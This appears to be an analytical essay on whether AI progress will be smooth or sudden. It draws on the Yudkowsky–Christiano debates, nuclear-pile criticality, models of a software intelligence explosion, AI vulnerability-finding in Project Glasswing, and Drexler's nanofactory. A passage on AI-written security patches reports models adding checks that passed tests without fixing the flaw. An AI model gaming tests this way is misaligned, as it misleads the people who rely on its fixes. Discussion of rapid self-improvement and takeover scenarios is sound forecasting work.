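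Part of Shah and colleagues' argument is about complements. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving something, the work divides into many smaller problems. If these problems are complements, a sudden solution to one leaves overall progress limited by the others. If they are substitutes, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to solve the easy problems first, so a single insight becomes less and less likely to produce a leap. By the same reasoning, Shah and colleagues argue, if a model suddenly improves at one narrow skill, its other abilities will probably limit what it can do with that skill in practice.

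Yudkowsky also starts from the idea that one missing part can hold back the rest, and he expects jumps as a result. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said this is why the returns to science look so uneven up close.

How much it helps to fix the worst part depends on how far that part lags behind the others. Suppose performance equals the quality of the worst part. In a field where work is under way on every part but far from finished, the parts might be at 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 48 percent, and perfecting the worst one would raise performance only from 10 to 12 percent. In a nearly complete technology, the worst part might be at 10 percent and all the others above 90, so perfecting it would raise performance from 10 to more than 90 percent.

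Suppose a project needs twenty parts, each of which either works or doesn't. The first nineteen breakthroughs would have no visible effect, but the twentieth would take the project from useless to working in one step. Complements alone therefore make jumps rarer but not smaller. To conclude that progress will be smooth, Shah and colleagues also need parts that improve gradually, and researchers who can tell which part is worst and switch to it. They do say that their argument depends on heavy investment, which makes both conditions more likely.

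How long a project stays one part short also depends on whether researchers can switch problems. Suppose twenty teams each look for a different necessary part, and every team has the same constant chance of success per year. On average, the project spends 28 percent of its total time missing only the last part, which would be about five years of an eighteen-year project. If successful teams can instead switch at once to the unsolved problems and be just as productive there, that share falls to 5 percent, or about eleven months of eighteen years, which leaves rivals much less time to catch up.

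Sometimes the missing part is the ability to put the others together. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said its ingredients probably had precedents scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. Unlike the first AlphaFold, the result was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out protein shapes. A rival with a list of all the ingredients would still have lacked the skill to combine them, which it couldn't easily buy. However, protein folding had attracted far less money than general AI has since, so the case doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' condition very well.

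Some apparent jumps in AI come from the way people score tests. If a test accepts an answer only when all twenty of its pieces are right, a model that gets each piece right 80 percent of the time scores 1 percent, one at 90 percent scores 12 percent, and one at 99 percent scores 82 percent. Shah and colleagues cite research that traces many sudden gains by language models to this kind of scoring. They add that this isn't fully reassuring, because people often care whether the whole answer is right. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, even if a finer measure shows steady improvement.

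The objection they find most compelling is that future AI might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. As a small example, telling language models to reason step by step started to help only once the models reached a certain size. They still expect the impact to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds, yet large jumps are rare. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that thresholds are common. He told Ngo that complicated systems usually contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that people imagine a single smooth curve for AI only because they don't yet know its details. Neither argument shows where any particular threshold lies.

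### Who can supply the missing part

Ngo expected AI's effects to build up gradually because people will do whatever the systems still can't. If an AI can do nineteen of the twenty steps of a job and a person can do the other one, the job can still be finished, but at the person's speed and price. It then improves bit by bit as the AI takes over more of the work.

Yudkowsky answered that having people fill the gaps in an AI's abilities yields "just marginally new things" until AI can do without the human economy, because wholly new things require many abilities that people lack. His argument holds if a project can succeed only when either people or the AI can do each step. If a project needs five abilities that no human has, an AI with four of them still leaves a gap that nobody can fill, so the project remains impossible until the AI has all five.

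So a lot depends on whether the most consequential projects are of this kind. Yudkowsky thought that inventing molecular nanotechnology would require abstract concepts that nobody has yet. But when Ngo asked what the result would look like if humans invented it, Yudkowsky expected equations or other concepts of a familiar type with new contents. That suggests people could eventually find these concepts. If so, human scientists could fill the gap left by a narrow AI that lacks them, although it might take decades.

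The two also disagreed about how much a missing concept matters in engineering. Ngo suggested that people could build early engines without firmly understanding the deep principles behind them. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until engineers could reason mathematically about quantities of heat. The historical record fits Ngo's view better. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, about half a century before Joseph Black measured latent heat and more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. But Newcomen's engines wasted nearly all their fuel, so they were useful mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Like the bad part in the table above, a concept that is missing altogether can ruin a machine's efficiency without stopping it.

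The cost of using people depends on when they have to step in as well as how often. A driverless car that handles 99 percent of situations saves almost none of a driver's wages if the other 1 percent arises without warning, because somebody has to sit at the wheel all the time. If the car can stop safely and signal for help, one person in an office can look after many cars, even though each car still handles the same 99 percent by itself.

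A laboratory could also try to buy the missing part, and Kremer's reasoning suggests that it would pay more than anyone else. But buying could ruin any plan to surprise its rivals, because suppliers and recruits would learn roughly what it was building and might conclude that the other nineteen parts were ready. The laboratory could keep the secret by developing the part itself, but then the capability might stay nearly complete for years.

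### Bottlenecks outside the technology

In Yudkowsky's example, a vaccine is designed in an hour instead of a day but still has to wait for a step that no designer controls. In a real case, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use eleven months later. Designing it instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1 percent.

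Part of the other 99 percent went to testing whether the vaccine was safe and whether it worked, which meant giving it to thousands of volunteers and waiting for enough people in the trial to catch the disease. A better design program wouldn't remove that stage unless regulators trusted it to predict the results. Even so, eleven months was fast, since most vaccines take years to go from design to approval. Governments sped things up by paying companies to overlap their trials and to start manufacturing before the results were in. The delay therefore depended partly on how much people were willing to pay and risk to shorten it.

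Yudkowsky thought that much of the economy worked like this. He told Ngo that GDP could already be twice as large if the law allowed people to build houses and hire freely, and that early AI might only raise that potential from twice to four times current GDP, with the same legal obstacles in place. He gave no calculation for either figure. On this view, growth needs both permission and technology, so better technology mostly increases a potential gain that the law still blocks. Yudkowsky expected this to continue until an AI could bypass the bureaucracy. Because the rules would have held back every earlier system, that AI would have a larger effect than its technical improvement over them would suggest.

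Yudkowsky made the same point to Christiano, who had described a stage at which AI makes AI research twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if every part of research sped up except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant overall output, including the effect of any bottlenecks that exist in practice, and that if a human gatekeeper always limited the overall speed, he would have been wrong.

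The backlog of software flaws in 2026 is a well-documented example of a human bottleneck. In April the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use its models to search important software for security flaws. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many without an outside review, and fixes had been released for 629.

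*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Both counts come from Anthropic's data. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products in the post that gives its count. The 629 is probably the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

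Even so, the backlog is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 (Openwall, 2026). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Amdahl's formula overstates the gain from speeding up the earlier stages here, because it describes a single job whose last stage starts as soon as the others finish. When jobs queue for the last stage and the people doing it are fully occupied, speeding up the earlier stages doesn't get any more jobs finished.

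Checking the reports was a bottleneck too. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and offered to send unchecked reports directly to projects that wanted them. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but passes the checking on to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

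AI might eventually write the fixes as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six serious, complicated flaws. Few patches closed every known line of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem. The researchers concluded that skilled engineers who know the code still have to supervise the work. The study began in May 2026 and used hard cases, so newer models may do better, and easier flaws may already need less supervision.

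Companies that employ such engineers have moved faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Careful checking also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own, much smaller search, checks every finding before reporting it and supplies evidence. It says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. These organisations are describing their own work, but their accounts suggest that money and skilled labour can supply much of what is missing.

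The same half-finished capability, a tool that finds flaws but can't fix them, may be worth more to an attacker. Defenders have to fix every dangerous flaw, so their repairs are complements. An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, so for the attacker the flaws are substitutes, and the ability to fix them is unimportant. By November, however, there was little sign that attackers were exploiting the flaws Anthropic had found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it had traced to the company.

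## Self-sustaining growth below and above its threshold

Some technologies help to make more of themselves. Neutrons in a uranium pile release more neutrons, a self-copying machine builds more machines, and an AI that does AI research helps to produce better AI researchers. For such a process, a small shortfall can determine whether growth continues. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of new events or units that each one produces. The process dies out if *k* is below one, unless something outside keeps feeding it, and grows if *k* is above one, until something limits it.

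In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky used this threshold against Christiano's argument that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. He said that, even in simple models, a process with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001. He had used the same example in his debate with Hanson, when he described the first nuclear pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

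### The first nuclear pile

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each layer raised *k*, the average number of new splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach one between layers 56 and 57.

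On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each short pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

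The levelling off follows from a short sum. If one event causes *k* others on average, and each of those causes *k* more, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as *k* is below one. A single event therefore leads to 10 events in all at *k* = 0.9, and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. A few uranium atoms are always splitting by themselves, so a pile below the threshold settles at a steady level that is proportional to this total. In an example from the US Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 a second at *k* = 0.6 and about 71,400 at *k* = 0.986.

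When *k* is above one, the sum has no limit, but it may grow slowly. The number of events per generation doubles about every 7 generations at *k* = 1.1, and about every 693 at *k* = 1.001. The table shows the total number of events that a single event has led to after a given number of generations.

| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
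| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

The two processes are hard to tell apart for the first hundred generations but very different after ten thousand. Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change in *k* can completely change the eventual outcome. But the change is sudden only if generations are short or *k* rises quickly, and crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee either.

The pile's output that day was also tiny, reaching about half a watt according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. If it had kept doubling at the same rate for another hour, it would in theory have passed 500 megawatts, though the heat would have wrecked the pile or changed *k* long before that. So the first self-sustaining pile had almost no immediate effect, as Christiano would expect of a first version, but only because Fermi turned it off.

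### What gave Fermi time

A neutron typically takes about a thousandth of a second or less to cause the next fission. At that rate, the 693 generations needed to double at *k* = 1.001 last at most about 0.7 seconds, too fast for anyone to move a rod by hand. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come out late, after fragments of the split atoms decay. Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, uses an average delay of 14 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation to about 0.09 seconds and the doubling time to 64 seconds. The same calculation at Fermi's *k* of 1.0006 gives a little under two minutes, close to what his team saw.

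The pile's intensity grew even more slowly closer to the threshold. Smyth reports that it took about four hours to double with a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position.

The late neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. If *k* exceeds one by more than their share, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth alone, and the doubling time drops sharply. In an example from training material by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the power of a reactor with *k* at 1.012 would rise more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress how narrow the gap between slow and fast growth is in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They credit Fermi's safety to his understanding of the physics, since he had few of the precautions that a modern reactor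 would require.

That understanding also let Fermi predict when the pile would become critical. During construction, his team measured the activity at the pile's centre and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when *k* reached one. They could extend the line to predict the layer at which this would happen. People can therefore tell how close a pile is to the threshold, but only if they know what to plot. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post made a related objection, that Fermi had a precise model of what would happen at layer 57, while Yudkowsky had only an analogy.

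### Machines that copy themselves

For a self-copying machine, *k* is the average number of working copies it makes before it wears out. If a machine attempts two copies in its lifetime, using the twenty-step process described earlier, and each step works 95 percent of the time, *k* is about 0.72. A hundred such machines would lead to about 350 in total, including the original hundred, before the line died out. If each step works 99 percent of the time, *k* is about 1.64, and the number of machines grows with each generation. The threshold, where *k* equals 1, is at about 96.6 percent per step, and there is no visible change in the machine at that point.

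With *k* at 1.64, one machine's descendants reach a million in about 28 generations. If a generation lasts twenty minutes, as it does for fast-growing bacteria, that takes about nine hours. If a generation lasts a year, the growth takes 28 years, and rivals have plenty of time to respond. With *k* at 1.1, the same growth takes 145 generations, which is about two days for the fast machine and 145 years for the slow one.

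These figures ignore the energy and materials that the machines need, and they assume that the machines receive no help. If people supply a component that the machines can't make, the machines can still multiply, but only as fast as people deliver it.

### The crossover argument

People already keep AI research going, so it can progress before AI alone can raise *k* above one. Christiano claims that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. His argument treats total progress as the sum of a human contribution, *x*, and an AI contribution, *y*, which is growing much faster. While *y* is small, the total grows at about the human rate. Growth speeds up as *y* catches up with *x*, and after that AI contributes most of the progress. Progress at the crossover should therefore still be fairly close to its earlier pace. Christiano compared this to culture overtaking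 biological evolution, and said the obvious prediction is that this happens when culture is as fast as evolution, not when it is infinitely fast.

The transition can still be quick. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that each year human research effort grows by about 4 percent and the effort AI could contribute grows at least 25-fold. If AI starts at 1 percent of the human contribution, total effort rises by 28 percent in the first year, nearly sixfold in the second and more than twentyfold in the third. The sum *x* + *y* never jumps, but its growth rate increases sharply over the three years. Progress would grow less than effort because new ideas get harder to find.

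Christiano, too, expected the later stages to be fast. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, then after three more, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody could draw the graph. "What would even be the Y-axis", he asked. He felt that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but admitted he couldn't say what had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how much better the results get for a fixed budget. For Go, he would use the players' Elo ratings. Yudkowsky thought such measurements would be interesting but didn't see that they measured anything important. Both men distrusted Elo ratings far above the human level, and Christiano conceded it might be hard to combine many tasks into one measure that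 people care about.

Yudkowsky instead compared AI with humans, who took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, an instant by evolution's standards. He said the equivalent gap for AI, between mediocre and great self-improvement, might be a month, or even an hour. This comparison has the same weakness he found in Christiano's argument, since it also relies on converting the pace of one process into that of a very different one.

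The crossover argument needs only a rough comparison of how much research humans and AI each get done, so it can survive without a perfect measure. Its assumption that *x* and *y* can be added is more doubtful, because adding them treats human and AI researchers as substitutes. If AI can't do some necessary step, Amdahl's law applies instead, and the crossover may come with a jump when AI learns to do that step.

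### Diminishing returns to research

Yudkowsky was already calling the pile an inexact analogy for AI in 2008. Each fission is much like the last, but programmers can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. They have to find new improvements, and they find the easy ones first.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a single parameter, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. "Software" means everything except hardware, including algorithms and training data. They count an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. This gives Yudkowsky's graph a vertical axis, although estimating how many extra copies a smarter AI is equivalent to takes guesswork.

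Suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed. Each doubling of software then needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before. But the better software also supplies twice as much research labour, so each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the last. The threshold is at *r* = 1, where the harder problems and the extra labour exactly cancel out.

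Eth and Davidson start with a doubling that takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If this second series continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 81 days, so some physical limit has to stop it first.

Falling just short of the threshold is therefore less serious for software than for the pile. The chain of events from any one fission ends if *k* is below 1, but in this model software keeps improving when *r* is below 1, though ever more slowly. Growth just below the threshold also stays close to growth just above it for a long time. If the first doubling takes 30 days, ten doublings take about 310 days when *r* is 0.99 and 291 days when it is 1.01.

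The starting speed can matter more than *r*. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes three days and *r* is 0.9. Progress slows throughout, but the first year still yields roughly as much progress as five years at the recent pace. The second year yields roughly a year and a half's worth.

### Evidence about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in research effort with past improvement in software. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research institute Epoch AI, which found a median of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these are above one, but the chess estimate is below one and the range for image recognition extends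 below it, so whether *r* is above one remains an open question.

Those figures describe a period when researchers also had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust the image-recognition figure for a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
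| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The last figure is their median, and they allow a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The result depends heavily on the second row, where Davidson and Houlden doubled the estimate after weighing small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, against studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that doubling, *r* would fall below one before the last adjustment. We can't tell from the data which side of the threshold AI research is on, and they seem to support at most a probability of about 60 percent that *r* is above one.

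Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to revise such estimates in both directions. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the improvement may have come from a few changes that help mainly in larger training runs. Without more hardware, AI researchers might not be able to repeat those gains.

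Better historical data might not resolve this. For example, published papers are a poor measure of research effort because language researchers borrow ideas from the rest of AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments instead. Evidence that AI is speeding up research isn't enough either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports signs in July 2026 that AI was helping the people who build OpenAI's coding tools, but this could happen whether *r* is above or below one.

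### What the models predict about speed

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Assuming that only software improves and computing power does not grow, they estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years.

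Crossing the threshold contributes little to the median result. Davidson and Houlden guess that the new researchers would at first make software progress about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up that never accelerated would still produce four years of overall progress in one. With their median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. They also assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits. It drops from 1.2 to the threshold of one a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. High values of *r* and distant limits produce the more extreme results.

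The eightfold figure is uncertain too. An earlier study asked five AI researchers about the same scenario, and their estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden's own simple model gives a 15-fold speed-up for software. The AIs in the model do 900 times as much thinking, but most of it is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments need computing power.

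The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model with a similar threshold. It compares how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments (its "research taste") with how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gives a 38 percent chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate until it neared physical limits. In the median run, superintelligence arrives five years after AI fully automates coding. Lifland's own estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, is two years. *AI 2027* put roughly the same interval at about thirteen months.

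The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did. This is in large part because the project now expects a smaller speed-up from AI that can automate some but not all of the research.

### Computing power and coordination

Davidson and Houlden's results rest on an assumption about complements. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. In the formula for combining parts, the number ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and labour grows 900-fold while computing power stays fixed. If ρ is zero, research output rises 30-fold. If ρ is −0.5, it rises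 less than fourfold, and even unlimited labour couldn't raise it beyond that limit.

Davidson and Houlden use a value equivalent to zero. According to Astral Codex Ten, an earlier model of Davidson's used −0.5 because that value fits the most similar cases in economics, but computing power kept growing in that model. One piece of evidence supports zero, the more favourable value. *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to make progress only 40 percent more slowly. Their answers may be weak evidence about a laboratory with hundreds of times as much labour and no new machines.

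Too many researchers can also get in one another's way. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if they couldn't divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks models of an intelligence explosion should include the technology for doing this, which may take time to develop.

Large training runs and other long steps could slow AI research much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. Eth and Davidson note that training a new system can take months, but they expect better algorithms to shorten the wait. As in a reactor, this limit would no longer hold if quick changes alone, such as better tools around an existing model, were enough to keep progress accelerating. The laboratory would then not have to wait for the next training run.

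### How fast the factor could climb

All these models assume that AI improves along roughly its present path. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. The algorithm wouldn't need to improve itself to get there. In terms of the pile, a few researchers would take *k* from far below one to far above it in a single step, and nobody would have long to use the near-complete version.

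Byrnes's main evidence is that the brain exists and that a fairly small genome can specify it. This makes it plausible that a simple, powerful algorithm exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how many person-years separate a weak version from a strong one. He offers his figure for that gap as a guess.

People might also hold the factor down deliberately. Eth and Davidson note that Covid's reproduction number stayed close to one for long periods in many countries because governments imposed restrictions when cases rose and dropped them when cases fell. They suggest that people could keep AI progress steady in a similar way, by adding barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. But this works only if people can react within a few doublings. Fermi's chain reaction doubled every two minutes, and he had a control rod within reach. At Davidson and Houlden's median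 starting speed, software would double about every eleven days, so it would double about eight times while a government took three months to agree on a restriction.

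## What almost-working nanotechnology could and could not do

The factory with twenty subsystems is imaginary, but Drexler published a detailed proposal for a molecular factory in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He later summarised it in an exchange of letters with Smalley, published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. In his design, conveyors carry reactive molecules to tiny positioning devices, which bring them together so that they bond in the intended place. Larger devices join the resulting parts into bigger parts, and so on up to products that people can hold, including more factories. Computers control the process. The factory might fit on a desk, and it does not release self-copying robots.

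### What is left when one function is missing

The factory depends on placing molecules. Chemists normally mix their ingredients in a liquid or gas, where molecules collide at random and the most reactive sites join. Drexler wants a machine to hold the molecules so that only the intended sites can meet. This is hard because a tool at that scale can't just let go of a molecule. It has to bond to the molecule and then break that bond at the right moment. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it away afterwards. If the placing step doesn't work, the conveyors and computers are useless. People could still make precise molecules by ordinary chemistry or in living cells, but only the kinds those methods can already produce.

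Even a tool that placed atoms perfectly would achieve little by itself. Drexler expects such tools to perform about a million steps a second. If each step added one carbon atom, a single tool would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Making the gram in a day would take nearly 600 billion tools.

The factory is supposed to supply its own tools by copying its parts. Forty rounds of doubling would turn one tool into about a trillion. Without copying, people would have to make every tool by the slow method that produced the first, and the factory would remain a laboratory instrument. But the factory only needs to copy the parts that nobody else can make. Ordinary industry can supply the computers, pumps and casing, though growth would then depend on deliveries.

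People could also supply the raw materials and energy. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop a factory of this kind, says it would need simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane, small amounts of a few other molecules, electricity and cooling. The factory's inability to gather these itself would matter little, since cities already pipe gas and supply electricity to buildings. If cooling were poor, people could run the factory more slowly.

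The same gap would rule out machines that have to multiply outdoors. *grey goo is unlikely*, a critical essay on self-copying nanomachines, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Machines made largely of something rare would have similar trouble outside controlled conditions. Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines would face this problem because they would copy themselves in the open air. A factory that depended on a gas pipe could contribute only if it made all the machines itself and somebody distributed them.

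If the factory couldn't join small parts into larger ones, it would produce only loose microscopic parts. Some of these might be very valuable, because drugs and catalysts work as separate molecules. But the factory couldn't make an engine unless ordinary machinery took over once the parts were big enough to handle.

Of these functions, only placing has no obvious substitute. People can make up for the missing supply lines and some of the missing assembly, but the factory will be slower and less independent. How much this matters depends on the factory's purpose. A factory without a supply system is nearly complete for an owner who wants cheap materials, but not for one who wants machines that spread by themselves.

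### One error in a billion

A factory could have all these functions and still make nothing that works, if it makes too many mistakes. Suppose a device needs a billion correct placements, a single wrong one ruins it, and nothing can repair it. With one error per billion placements on average, the chance that a device works is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^{9}} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

A machine that makes one error per hundred million placements gets 99.999999 percent of them right, but its chance of building a working device is only about $e^{-10}$, or 0.0045 percent. It needs about 22,000 attempts on average to produce one, compared with two or three for the first machine.

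An engineer would try to avoid this problem by building the device from small modules and testing each one. Suppose the device has a thousand modules, each with a million placements, and the engineer throws away every module that fails its test.

| Error rate per placement | Chance of success if built in one piece | Average number of modules built per working device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 1,000 |
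| 1 in 1 billion | 37% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0045% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10 million | practically zero | 1,105 |
| 1 in 1 million | practically zero | 2,718 |
| 1 in 100,000 | practically zero | 22 million |

At one error per hundred million, where building in one piece is almost hopeless, the modular builder wastes about 1 percent of the modules. At one error per million, the builder throws away nearly two-thirds of them but still gets a device. A threshold remains, since the waste becomes enormous at one error per 100,000. But modular building can use a machine a thousand times less accurate than building in one piece requires, and smaller modules would lower the requirement further.

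These figures assume that the tests never miss a fault and that the modules always join correctly. But even a poor test is much better than none. If it misses one faulty module in a hundred, about 90 percent of finished devices work when the error rate is one per hundred million placements, and about 35 percent work when it is one per ten million.

Spare modules can also partly replace testing. If a device has 1,020 interchangeable modules and needs any 1,000 of them, it works more than 99 percent of the time at one error per hundred million, without any inspection. This holds only if a faulty module stops working without damaging its neighbours.

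Living cells combine several of these methods. The enzymes that copy DNA insert roughly one wrong building block in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce this to about one in a billion. Drexler also relies on spare parts to cope with failures, and he expects, based on calculations, that placement will be as reliable as switching in a computer. No such factory exists, so nobody can measure its error rate or know which row of the table it would be in.

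### The dispute over feasibility

Smalley thought the basic step was impossible, in which case error correction wouldn't help. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. These fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

In a 2003 open letter, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The machine holds whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

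Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes work only in water, and that a machine working in water couldn't make silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials modern technology needs. He wanted to know what dry version of enzyme chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any.

Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Holding the molecules in position would do much of what an enzyme does, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or aim for a different product. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but not the desired one. He suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

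The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presents Smalley's remark about enzymes as a change of position. It was a small concession, since the point he conceded was already clear from living cells. Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water as their medium, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents containing hardly any water. Drexler was right that Smalley's argument about fingers did not apply to his design, but he mainly referred Smalley to the calculations in his book on the question of which reactions would work.

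By the end, their disagreement was about how many reactions a positioning machine could carry out reliably, and neither had the measurements to settle it. Drexler called for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the question. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such systems would achieve.

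Feasibility may therefore come in degrees. If only a few reactions work, a molecular factory might make a few materials very well but be unable to make its own parts. It would look like an early version of Drexler's factory, but no amount of further work would turn it into the full version. From the outside, a project stuck for this reason could look the same as one that was a single discovery short of success.

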